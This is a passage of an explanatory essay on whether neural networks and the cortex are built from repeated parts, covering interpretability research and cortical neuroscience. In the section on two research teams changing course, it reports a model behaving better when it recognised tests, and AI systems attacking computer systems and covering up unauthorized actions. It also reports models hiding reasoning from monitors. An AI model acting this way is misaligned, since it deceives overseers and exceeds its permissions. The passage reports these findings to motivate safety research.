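In the layer that contains the ten curve detectors, this produced clusters that largely agree with the families the team had proposed by hand. It also recovered the symmetry of individual features. A line detector matches itself after half a turn, while a curve detector does so only after a full turn.

The method removes much of the work for rotations and reflections, but the researcher has to choose the transformation in advance and be able to apply it to the input. Rotating a photograph is easy, and Gorton suggests trying changes of scale or hue next. There is no equally simple way to lengthen a dog's snout in a photograph.

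### From families to large models

*Interpretability Dreams* extends the argument to models with millions of neurons or more. The number of possible activation patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can study the patterns one at a time. Splitting them into features solves that problem, but it may leave far too many features to study. Olah hopes that the features have a structure of their own, such as feature families. A person might then understand a network by learning that structure, just as they can understand a database with millions of entries by learning how it is organised.

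Language models show some hints of such families. Olah mentions neurons that seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language, which would form a family with two variables, token and language. If the family covered 1,000 tokens in 20 languages, it would have 20,000 members, and one sentence could describe them all. Families for emotions or prominent people are also easy to imagine. But most of Olah's examples come from image models, and he thinks superposition has made similar structure much harder to find in language models.

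Families might also be easier to find if related features are close together in the network. In image models whose layers are divided into separate branches, similar neurons tend to be in the same branch. This pattern doesn't hold in later layers, and Olah again suspects that superposition is the cause.

Universality would let researchers reuse explanations across models as well as within them. The strongest form would let them compile what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features" and look up the features they find in each new model. If universality is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. In intermediate cases, some lessons would carry over and researchers would have to learn others from scratch. Olah expects at least some universality and speculates that many circuits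 may, like induction heads, form across models and visibly improve their predictions.

He calls all of this extremely speculative. He also thinks it quite possible that this kind of structure will not be enough and that interpretability will have to rely on AI.

### How exceptions limit the saving

The earlier cost estimate assumed that every instance fits its pattern, but the saving also depends on how many do not. Suppose a network has *N* parts in families of *m*. Explaining one part from scratch costs *c*, and checking whether another part really is a copy costs *v*. A share *e* of the parts turn out to be exceptions that need their own explanation. The total cost is

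(*N*/*m*)*c* + *Nv* + *eNc*

Suppose a network has 1,000 parts in families of ten, and one part in five is an exception that needs its own explanation. Each explanation takes ten hours and each check takes half an hour. Explaining one member of each family takes 1,000 hours, checking all the parts takes 500, and explaining the exceptions takes 2,000. The total is 3,500 hours, compared with 10,000 for explaining every part separately.

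Larger families reduce only the first 1,000 hours, so the total stays above 2,500 hours however large the families are. The table shows the total hours for different shares of exceptions.

| Share of exceptions | Families of 10 | Families of 100 | Lower limit for any family size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 600 | 500 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 3,500 | 2,600 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 6,500 | 5,600 | 5,500 |

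Under these assumptions, the method cuts the work to a tenth only if fewer than 5% of cases are exceptions, even when families are very large. With families of ten, it stops saving time when exceptions reach 85%.

The numbers are invented, and the real ones could be very different. Olah and colleagues do not estimate how common exceptions are in InceptionV1. An exception might also need less than a full explanation if the part differs from its family in only one respect. But the calculation leaves out the time it takes to find the families, which would reduce the savings.

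The effort an explanation takes depends heavily on how thorough it has to be. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the curve family and spent months on it, yet they say they understood the basics at first glance, and that this is usually possible with other families. If a glance is enough, *c* is hardly larger than *v*, and grouping neurons into families saves almost no work. Grouping saves a great deal when the purpose requires months of study, but each exception then takes a lot of work too.

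A thorough explanation also depends on careful checking. A quick check that misses half the exceptions would cut the 3,500 hours to 2,500, but only because 100 parts that work differently would go unexplained.

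## The case that shared parts leave most of the work undone

Critics of explaining networks through recurring parts doubt that a short list of parts could cover the cortex or a language model, or that explaining every part on the list would help researchers much in understanding the whole system. Few of them deny that some parts recur.

### Many kinds of block in the cortex

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) asked whether the search for a single canonical circuit was misguided. Nearly four decades after the idea appeared, neuroscientists still hadn't agreed on the circuit's anatomy or function. Marcus and colleagues also saw little evidence that a uniform architecture could account for language or abstract thought. They suggested that the cortex may contain many different blocks, each performing an elementary computation that the brain can use in many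 ways.

A companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for The Atoms of Neural Computation*, includes a table of ten such computations. Some belong to particular regions, such as working memory in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Others, including divisive normalisation and information routing, are common to many areas. Marcus and colleagues call the table a preliminary guess, and they care more about cataloguing blocks than about the particular entries.

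One entry is variable binding. To understand a sentence, the brain has to record that "dog" is the subject, and the same machinery has to work when the subject is "cat". In one proposal, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex acts as an address that determines where else in that region the brain stores or updates information. In another, the brain multiplies a pattern of activity for "subject" by a pattern for "dog", using connections that would work as well for "cat". In a third, the brain links the two by making their neurons oscillate in step. Nobody knew which of these the brain uses, if any. The table lists 17 possible ways of carrying out its ten computations, and Marcus and colleagues did not try to be exhaustive.

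This view still allows researchers to understand the cortex by parts. Ten or even fifty kinds of block would be a short list for a cortex with perhaps hundreds of areas, and a good explanation of variable binding would apply to any sentence. But researchers could no longer study V1 and expect the results to hold everywhere. They would have to find out which blocks each area contains, and some of the most interesting blocks would be in areas that are hard to study. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* also describes the blocks as reconfigurable. If so, researchers would also need to know how each block is currently configured.

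Marcus and colleagues think the visible similarity between cortical areas may be superficial. The shapes and positions of the cells could follow a shared template while molecular rules specific to each area determine the final connections. For example, two groups of cells in cortical layer V might look the same even though one forms synapses only with cells that carry a matching molecule and the other adjusts its synapses according to activity. Researchers would have to trace the connections in detail to tell these circuits apart.

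Marcus and colleagues also question the experiments that Bennett cites, in which auditory cortex learned to process visual input. The experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which might well share a method of recognising patterns. The rewired auditory cortex kept some of its original properties, and the resulting vision had defects. They add that nobody seemed to have published a successful attempt to redirect visual input to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex, though this is weak evidence unless we know how many people had tried.

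Defenders of uniformity can reply that the areas share a way of learning. According to *My computational framework for the brain*, all parts of the neocortex run the same generic learning algorithm, to a first approximation. The algorithm's settings, including the density of each type of neuron and the threshold for making new connections, vary between regions. One algorithm could then have learned all ten computations in the table.

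Language models have made this reply more plausible. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues could still write that deep learning had made few inroads into reasoning and natural language. Transformers, which stack many copies of the same kind of layer, now do both. Their success shows that a highly uniform architecture can handle language, though not that the cortex is uniform. But the copies don't stay alike, because training gives each its own weights.

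### The difficulty of what a model learns

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the blogger 1a3orn (2023) argued that a model is hard to understand because of the subject it learns. The essay is a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who, as 1a3orn reads them, blame the giant matrices of weights in current systems and want to build AI from something easier to interpret.

1a3orn offers a thought experiment about a completely different kind of model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 does. Because people write about so many real and imagined things, this model would also have to represent an enormous amount about the world. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that it, too, would be very hard to interpret at first. Models built from matrices may even be the easiest to interpret, because researchers can copy digital weights and run the calculations in step. A more brain-like system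 might fire asynchronously and store its weights in physical devices that are difficult to read.

No experiment supports this argument, but it is plausible, and it limits how much repeated parts can explain. Suppose a model stores the address of every coffee shop in San Francisco. Understanding how it stores one address won't reveal the others. But the model might use one circuit to retrieve them all, in which case a researcher could explain that circuit once and check the addresses only when they mattered. The argument therefore implies that a complete description of a large language model must be long, even if the model has few mechanisms.

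In an optimistic essay about interpretability, 1a3orn compares today's researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs at Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, from which Johannes Kepler later worked out the laws of planetary motion. The comparison works better for mechanisms than for facts, since no law would predict where the coffee shops are. It is also unclear how well it applies to the many rules of thumb a model may learn, such as ways to tell that a reviewer is being sarcastic. These rules could be too numerous to list and too irregular to summarise.

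A later commenter on the essay agreed with it and cited Anthropic's success in extracting features from a Claude model, but added the condition that what looks inscrutable must be "organized and regular and repeatable". 1a3orn's argument gives no reason to think that most of a language model meets this condition.

### A chip with one kind of transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier team had photographed a nearly identical chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough to simulate it. The chip has 3,510 transistors, all of one physical type. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

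"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checking whether three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered only for some of the games. The transistors help carry out simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a particular game, but a researcher who saw the same results in neurons might conclude that some were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

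Recording from the transistors was misleading too. Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five examples that Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting it.

The chip is an extreme case of repeated parts, because anyone who understands one transistor understands all 3,510. But that knowledge reveals almost nothing about how the processor works. Similarly, in many neural networks, every neuron applies the same simple formula, and knowing it reveals almost nothing about how the network works.

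Engineers understand the processor through larger parts. A few transistors make a logic gate, several gates make a circuit that adds two binary digits, and several of these adders can add whole bytes. A student who learns how the small adder works can apply the explanation to every digit. Jonas and Kording give this as an example of the kind of understanding they want, and it depends heavily on repeated circuits. Their study is therefore strong evidence against looking for the explanation in identical hardware, but it isn't evidence against motifs in learned circuits.

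It does show how hard such motifs can be to find. Other researchers had already run an algorithm on part of the chip's wiring diagram to look for circuit motifs and sort the transistors into types. One type contained transistors that store a value, and two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Jonas and Kording call this superficially impressive but nowhere near an understanding of the processor. That seems a little harsh, since the algorithm found real differences in function among physically identical parts. Still, a list of inverters doesn't explain how the chip adds numbers, and Jonas and Kording knew of no algorithm that could go much further than sorting parts into types.

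Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. In neural networks, activation patching comes closer to meeting this condition than simple ablation, which has the same weakness as the chip experiment. If a language model fails at a task after a researcher removes an attention head, the head may do something general that many other tasks also need.

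Neural networks may also lack the tidy structure that makes processors understandable. A small team designed the 6502 processor over a few years, and engineers have names for its modules. A neural network learns its circuits through training, which does not reward it for using standard parts. Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains.

Even a complete explanation of the processor would not explain *Donkey Kong*, because the same processor runs all three games and each game's rules are in its own program. A language model has no separate program, so its weights have to hold both the general-purpose circuits and everything specific the model has learned. If 1a3orn's argument is right, motifs might explain the circuits well and still leave much of that specific knowledge unexplained.

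### Automating the steps a human takes

Researchers may not need repetition if explaining each part takes little enough effort. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano took this view in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), a response to Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals. He called the comments off the cuff and said he was not an expert in interpretability.

Christiano thought it was too early to worry about scale, because researchers almost never had a good understanding of even a small piece of a network. Once they did, he thought there was a very good chance they could automate the literal steps a human takes, efficiently enough for the largest models. Each piece they explained might also teach them something general about how networks are organised.

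He proposed that researchers test their understanding of part of a network by replacing it with something they wrote themselves, without making the network perform worse. This is much harder than writing the short descriptions of neurons that language models can now produce automatically. *Curve Circuits* had reported a preliminary version of this test. Setting InceptionV1's curve neurons to zero reduced its accuracy by 3.3%, and putting handmade curve detectors in their place recovered half of the loss.

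Christiano considered this the most exciting part of the work, but he had reservations. The sample was small enough that the result could be noise. Setting neurons to zero might also do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half of the loss. And curve detectors could be among the easiest circuits to understand.

The team had also looked for patterns that would let them simplify many neurons at once. Christiano thought this made the work unnecessarily hard, and that understanding a curve detector for a single orientation really well would have been fine. He expected future researchers to work on smaller parts, "since we won't always have so much equivariance". Families of rotated copies are therefore convenient for his plan but not necessary.

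He was more worried about the parts that are hard to explain. He feared that as models grow, their most interpretable parts get easier to understand while their least interpretable parts get harder. Researchers could then report understanding more and more features without making progress on the parts that most needed explaining. The earlier estimate of the effort required would also be too low, because it assumed that an exception takes no longer to explain than an ordinary part.

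Christiano suspected that many neurons would be complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts, though he called this an intuition and said he had almost no first-hand experience of interpretability. He thought a neuron in a powerful system might be like a transistor, which takes part in so many activities that listing its meanings would be pointless. But he admitted that existing image models had turned out to be less messy than he would have predicted.

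Olah's doubt about trusting one AI to audit another applies to this plan too. Automation also needs a successful human procedure to copy, and there may not be one for the hardest neurons. Christiano's fallback was to write a different algorithm that people fully understand and that performs as well as the network. He did not know whether this was possible. It would require people to build arbitrarily complex systems out of parts they can understand.

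A commenter on his post suggested another way to make a network easier to understand, which would work even if no two of its pieces were alike. If the activity in one half of the network reveals little about the activity in the other, a researcher can study each half separately, and perhaps divide each again.

### Two research teams change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for AI safety, chooses a measurable task to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

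Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did not need to trace a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

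The DeepMind team was also disappointed with progress towards full reverse-engineering. Superposition was still a problem, especially where features spread across several layers. Sparse autoencoders left persistent errors. Models had begun to work over many steps and use outside tools, which made their behaviour harder to trace. Other components can also compensate for an ablated one, which hides the ablation's effect.

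A network full of repeated circuits could have every one of these problems, so they don't show that circuits fail to recur. Self-repair may even involve a kind of repetition, if the components that compensate do the same job as the one researchers disabled.

The team comes closest to this question in a footnote, where it suggests that networks have some legible structure and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics. The legible structure accounts for the main factors in a network's behaviour, but the heuristics also matter for performance. The team thinks interpretability has succeeded with the legible structure and made little progress on the heuristics. If this is right, researchers could explain every common motif and still miss much of what makes a model perform well. But the team calls this an overall interpretation, does not estimate how much of a model the heuristics make up, and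 says its decision did not depend on this interpretation.

The new approach could make a catalogue of motifs harder to build. The DeepMind team tries to learn within about two weeks whether an exploratory project is working, but a catalogue might become useful only after years of work. Under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that a focus on impact steers people away from important science, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their discoveries would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods now have to beat less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, so the work that survives may not be what produces understanding. The team accepts that full reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and regards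 it as one bet among several.

Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

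Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss more problems. The team wants better ways to monitor activations directly.

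These reasons do not depend on a finding about how often motifs recur either, since they would justify the change even if motifs were common but slow to catalogue. The decision is weak evidence that repeated parts were not quickly reducing the work of full explanation, because the team would have had less reason to change course if they had been. Lindsey also describes new work on model cognition at different levels of abstraction, which could still turn up repeated parts. In the 6502 processor, such parts were easy to miss among the transistors but obvious at the level of gates and adders.

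## Is the cortex uniform?

An explanation of one cortical area applies to another only as far as the two are alike. Researchers have compared areas by counting their neurons, sorting the neurons into types, tracing connections and recording electrical activity. In one series of experiments, they also sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. The results disagree partly because areas can match on one measure, such as the number of neurons, and differ on another, such as wiring.

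### Counting neurons

Rockel, Hiorns and Powell provided the classic evidence for uniformity in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex* (1980). They counted every neuron in narrow strips running from the surface of the cortex to the white matter, the mass of nerve fibres beneath it. Each strip was 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick. The samples covered six areas, including motor, touch and visual cortex, in mice, rats, cats, macaques and humans.

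V1 in monkeys and humans had about 260 neurons per strip. Everywhere else in the five species, the average was between 102 and 115, even though some areas have much thicker cortex than others. The canonical microcircuit came from V1 too, but in cats, where the count was similar to that in other areas.

Two observers counted independently, and the team checked results that looked wrong. When the count in human V1 was lower than in other primates, they restained the sections and found small cells that the first stain had missed. The count in the neighbouring area stayed at about 110, so the new stain did not raise counts everywhere. But the team used only two animals of each species apart from the macaque, and sampled small parts of each area.

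Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group later counted neurons across whole brains by dissolving the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that belong to neurons and counting a sample. In 2008 the group reported that the number of neurons under each square millimetre of cortex varies between primate species. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives averages of 122,998 for the squirrel monkey, 80,064 for humans and 10,752 for the elephant.

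Rockel and colleagues estimated that their processing shrank tissue by 18% in each direction. Corrected for this shrinkage, 110 neurons per strip is roughly 100,000 per square millimetre. The human average is reasonably close to this, but the elephant average is about a tenth of it. None of the five species in the 1980 study had a brain larger than a human's.

The number of neurons also varies within one cortex. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* cites studies of primates in which neurons were densest in visual areas at the back of the brain and least dense at the front. The number under each square millimetre of cortex varied too, so differences in thickness did not fully offset the differences in density. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* describes these differences as gradients across the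 whole cortex, which a study of six sites could easily miss.

For *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013) cut the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman's brain into 101 slices and counted the cells in each. A single relationship connected the volume of the cortex to its number of neurons everywhere except the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, which followed a different one. The prefrontal cortex had an ordinary number of neurons for its volume, but a larger share of them sent fibres through the white matter. The study covered only one brain, and most slices contained several areas, so averaging would have hidden differences between neighbouring areas.

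However, Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the 1980 experiments with modern counting methods and confirmed the original result, so a simple counting error is unlikely. The best explanation may be that Rockel and colleagues were roughly right about the places they sampled but wrong to generalise to all mammals, though one of the methods could also be biased.

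Neuron density varies across the cortex, but the variation may follow a regular pattern. *Ubiquitous lognormal distribution of neuron densities in mammalian cerebral cortex* compares cortical areas in seven species, from mouse to human, and finds that their neuron densities follow the same skewed distribution, with many areas of moderate density and a few very dense ones. This distribution helps a researcher estimate the density of an unstudied area, but it doesn't show what the neurons there do.

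### Types of neuron

In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), Tasic and colleagues sorted nearly 24,000 cells by the genes they use. The cells came from two distant parts of the mouse cortex, V1 and a frontal area involved in movement. Almost all the inhibitory types of neuron appeared in both areas, but most of the excitatory types appeared in only one. This makes some sense, since mainly excitatory cells send fibres to other parts of the brain, and the destinations depend on the area.

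Cortical areas can contain the same cell type in very different amounts. *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers* mapped neurons that contain the protein calbindin, many of which are inhibitory, in three marmosets. Their density ranged from about 5,000 to 30,000 per cubic millimetre. Areas with more neurons overall had more of these cells, and the cells also made up a larger share of the total. Dense and sparse areas therefore differ in their mix of neurons as well as in how tightly the neurons are packed.

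Results from mice may make the cortex look more uniform than it is in primates. According to *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization*, earlier studies found that the main excitatory cells differ in shape between V1 and prefrontal cortex, and that this difference is much more prominent in macaques than in mice. This could be a problem for researchers who rely on mouse results to understand human planning or language.

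The division into cortical layers looks more general. *Gene expression profiling enables refined parcellation of cortical layers* used patterns of gene activity to identify six layers in macaque V1 and in frontal, parietal and temporal areas. Many of the genes that mark these layers are the same in humans and macaques.

### Tracing connections

Most attempts to describe the circuit have relied on V1. In *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, Beul and Hilgetag (2015) argue that V1 is a poor model for the rest of the cortex because it has the highest density of neurons and the most clearly separated layers. At the other extreme, some areas have no distinct layer IV, which in V1 receives most of the fibres from the thalamus. Beul and Hilgetag think such different tissue is unlikely to have the same connections.

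Their best evidence is an experiment by Kätzel and colleagues on three areas of mouse cortex. They used light to activate inhibitory cells at chosen places and mapped which excitatory cells received the inhibition. Inhibition within a layer was similar in all three areas, but inhibition between layers differed. In primary visual cortex, it ran between the upper, middle and deep layers. In touch cortex, there was none between the upper and deep layers, and in motor cortex, there was no substantial inhibition between any layers.

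Beul and Hilgetag interpret this as a trend in which inhibition between cortical layers weakens as the layers become less distinct. Three areas are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they also differ in function. Beul and Hilgetag add that differences in cell shape could have distorted the comparison.

They then reviewed studies of rodent frontal cortex to draw a tentative circuit for areas without a distinct cortical layer IV. In their diagram, excitatory cells in the upper layers drive both excitatory and inhibitory cells in the deep layers, and vice versa. Inhibitory cells act only within their own group of layers. Some of the evidence comes from a neighbouring kind of cortex, and they found no study that had looked for one of the inhibitory connections missing from the diagram.

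Beul and Hilgetag present this circuit as a counterpoint to the one in V1, but they find it strikingly similar to the simplified diagram that Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge published in 1989. The proposed circuit therefore has roughly the same form even without a whole cortical layer. Researchers disagree about the circuit's finer details, however, even in the cat's V1. One large data set suggests that layers III and V excite each other, and another suggests that layers III and IV do.

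Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd took a position between these descriptions in *The neocortical circuit: themes and variations* (2015). They argued that a small number of main classes of neuron have very similar properties and connections across areas, and that each area modifies this basic pattern. They compared the areas to serially homologous body parts, such as the vertebrae of a spine.

Most of these circuit diagrams combine small samples of neurons from many animals. A better test would reconstruct every neuron and synapse in matching pieces of several areas and compare them. Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021), in *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, recommend doing this for several areas and species. They consider the similarities already found to be enormous support for the canonical microcircuit, but they also cite differences between areas and between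 species. They estimate that an electron microscope needs 151 days to image a quarter of a cubic millimetre, after which researchers still have to trace the cells.

In 2025 the MICrONS project published a reconstruction that allows part of this test. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a block of tissue from one mouse, containing V1 and parts of three higher visual areas. The block holds more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before removing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the neurons' responses with their connections. Software traced the cells, and the team corrected the tracing for only some of them.

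*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that excitatory neurons with similar responses to videos are more likely to connect to each other. Earlier studies had found this in the upper cortical layers of V1. The new study also found it in higher visual areas, across several cortical layers, and in connections in both directions between areas.

This is good evidence for a shared wiring rule, because the team applied the same measurements to all the areas in the same animal. But these are neighbouring visual areas, where one would most expect similar wiring. The reconstruction can't show whether motor or prefrontal cortex follows the rule. Even if researchers know that similar neurons tend to connect, they still have to find out what the neurons in each new area respond to.

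### Rhythms across the cortical layers

In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* (2024), Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues looked for uniformity in the cortex's activity. They inserted probes with 16 to 32 contacts through the depth of the cortex in five macaques. Each contact recorded the combined electrical activity of many nearby cells. At every frequency, the team compared the signal's strength at each contact with its strength at the contact where it was strongest.

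Fast rhythms, from 50 to 150 cycles per second, were strongest in the upper cortical layers, and slower ones, from 10 to 30 cycles per second, were strongest in the deep layers. The averages for all 14 areas showed this pattern, including a premotor area without a clear layer IV. The team calls it a motif, although it is a pattern of activity, not connections. The pattern was similar in marmosets and humans, but less so in mice.

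The pattern was less reliable in single recordings. Researchers identified opposing gradients by eye in 61% of 810 recordings from six of the areas. An automatic method found them in 64%, and a version that could adjust the frequency ranges found them in 81%. Recordings from the same area resembled each other more than recordings from different areas, which suggests that each area has its own slight variation of the pattern.

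Mackey, Duecker and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, applied the automatic methods to their own recordings from V1 and two regions of auditory cortex. They could measure the pattern in 61–64% of the recordings and concluded that it was "common but by no means universal". The original team had also proposed that the point where the two gradients cross marks cortical layer IV, but Mackey and colleagues found that it did so in only 29–33% of their recordings.

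The original team replied in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies* (Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues, 2025). They analysed 64 of the critics' recordings by eye and found the pattern in 66%. They detected it with a revised algorithm in 78% of the critics' recordings and 80% of their own, but not reliably in random noise or in recordings whose contacts they had shuffled. They also had supporting data from two other laboratories.

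The two sides had therefore found the pattern about equally often before the algorithm was revised. They mostly disagree about whether to call a pattern ubiquitous if it appears in the average for every area but not in every recording. A rate of 61% means that the recordings cannot establish the pattern at every site, though a badly angled probe or a noisy signal could have hidden it in some of the other 39%. Outside researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain-wave claim* thought that the pattern exists, though one called the original conclusions about its generality "way too optimistic".

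The dispute about layer IV is harder to settle because the two groups located the layer differently. Mackey and colleagues located it where current first flows into cells after a sight or sound. Major and colleagues call this circular because it tests one electrical marker against another, and they prefer to use the tiny burns that the original team made to mark probe positions. But 18 of the 24 marked positions were in two areas, one parietal and one prefrontal, and only three were in V1. According to The Transmitter, the critics' success rate was especially low in visual cortex, at 8%. Both groups could be right if the crossing point follows layer IV in some areas and not in others, but the cortex would then not be uniform in this respect.

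Even a shared rhythm would be indirect evidence about wiring, because these signals add up the activity of thousands of cells, and different circuits could produce similar totals. An area with no distinct cortical layer IV can still have orderly activity across its depth. *Laminar architecture of visual and auditory responses in the supplementary eye field* reports structured patterns of current in one such frontal area in every monkey tested.

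### Sending visual signals to the auditory cortex

If areas differ mainly in their inputs, changing an area's input early in life should change what it becomes. Mriganka Sur's group tested this by operating on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound. That part then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur described the resulting cortex in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). Many of its cells responded to edges of a particular orientation, about as selectively as cells in V1 do. Cells with the same preference were grouped together, as in V1, but the map of orientations was less orderly. The long sideways connections within the cortex were patchier and more regular than in normal auditory cortex, though less so than in V1.

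The ferrets could use this cortex to see. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) taught ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, then presented lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

These experiments show that input determines a surprising amount of what a sensory area does. The remaining abnormalities are harder to interpret. The disorderly map could mean that auditory cortex has some fixed wiring of its own. It could also come from the input, since the auditory part of the thalamus is not built to relay images. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean objected that the result might not extend to prefrontal areas, because both areas in the experiments are primary sensory cortex.

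The sideways connections in the rewired ferrets count against the strictest version of the canonical microcircuit, in which auditory and visual cortex have the same wiring from the start and differ only in the signals they receive. If that were true, rewired cortex would not need new connections to process images, but in the ferrets the new input changed the connections. This fits better with the idea that areas share rules of development and learning, which build somewhat different circuits from different inputs.

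### What remains of the column

Mountcastle's original proposal was about columns, and the evidence that columns are a universal unit is weaker than the evidence for a shared circuit. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that the column is a structure without a function. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) reports some of their examples from animals that lack columns. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond selectively to the orientation of an edge, but these cells do not form columns. In many primates, V1 contains alternating bands of cells that favour the left or right eye. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked these bands, and others had them in only part of V1, though their vision was intact.

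This is close to a natural ablation experiment, and it is strong evidence that the animals do not need these particular columns to see. It does not show that all columns are useless, or that the circuit inside them has no function, since the same cells could carry out the same computation without being grouped together.

Haueis and Margulies describe two more problems. First, anatomists have not found clear boundaries between columns. Mountcastle tried to solve this by proposing much narrower minicolumns, held together by strong vertical connections. But later work found that 90% of synapses link to neurons more than 100 micrometres away, well outside the minicolumn. Second, many areas have no columnar responses. For example, maps of different properties in primary auditory cortex often occupy only some of the cortical layers.

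Wallace, Zobay and colleagues (2022), in *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, looked for minicolumns in the V1 of nine species, identifying them by long vertical bundles of nerve fibres. They found minicolumns in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and guinea pigs. Mice, rats, ferrets, pigs and hedgehogs had only shorter bundles, confined to one or two cortical layers. Even among the species with minicolumns, density varied from about 300 per square millimetre in parts of human V1 to nearly 1,300 in the apes.

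Wallace and colleagues did find a possible link to function. The estimated total number of bundles in V1, long or short, correlated strongly with how sharply a species sees. But the study compared only a few species, which differ in many other ways, and it had only one animal from some of them.

Haueis and Margulies propose that scientists should retire a concept when it persistently fails at its central purpose. The concept of the cortical column was meant to identify a building block with clear boundaries that performs the same computation everywhere. Its problems have lasted for seven decades despite better methods, so Haueis and Margulies conclude that scientists should retire it from that role. Columns do exist in some areas, and researchers can still study their development or use them to test new imaging techniques.

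Replacing the column is a separate decision, and makes sense only for researchers who still want a common building block. Horton and Adams do not, and would have researchers describe each area's circuits individually. Haueis and Margulies consider the canonical microcircuit the leading candidate for such a building block. It describes connections between cell types without giving them a width, so it needs no boundaries, and it allows neighbouring cells to respond differently. Whether it holds across all mammals is still open.

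The canonical microcircuit avoids these problems largely because it involves fewer claims. If Mountcastle's account of the column were right, researchers would know where each unit begins, how its cells respond and that it does the same job as the next one. The microcircuit specifies only which types of cell tend to excite or inhibit which others. That is easier to defend but less useful to someone who hoped to explain one unit and apply the explanation to the rest.

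### The level at which the cortex is uniform

The general plan of the cortex is fairly uniform. A neuroscientist examining an unstudied area of a mammal's cortex could reasonably expect to find the familiar broad classes of excitatory and inhibitory cells, arranged in recognisable layers, though one layer might be faint or missing. They could also expect the excitatory cells to excite one another strongly and nearby inhibitory cells to restrain them. They could expect a sensory area, at least, to be able to learn from unusual inputs.

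The number of neurons, the proportion of each type and the amount of inhibition between layers all vary across cortical areas. Circuits with strong feedback are sensitive to such differences, so areas that share a circuit plan could respond quite differently to the same input.

This means that explaining the cortex may well require understanding only a small number of basic patterns, *K*. But the effort of checking each instance, *r*, is still large because it includes measuring the connections and finding out what the cells represent. The visual areas in the MICrONS mouse suggest that areas of the same type may need less checking.

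### Why researchers still disagree about the computation

The shared plan is compatible with many theories. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (Bennett, 2020) lists four leading theories of sensory cortex: predictive coding, Bayesian inference, adaptive resonance theory and hierarchical temporal memory. In all four, sensory cortex predicts its input and higher areas work on the output of lower ones, but the theories explain this differently.

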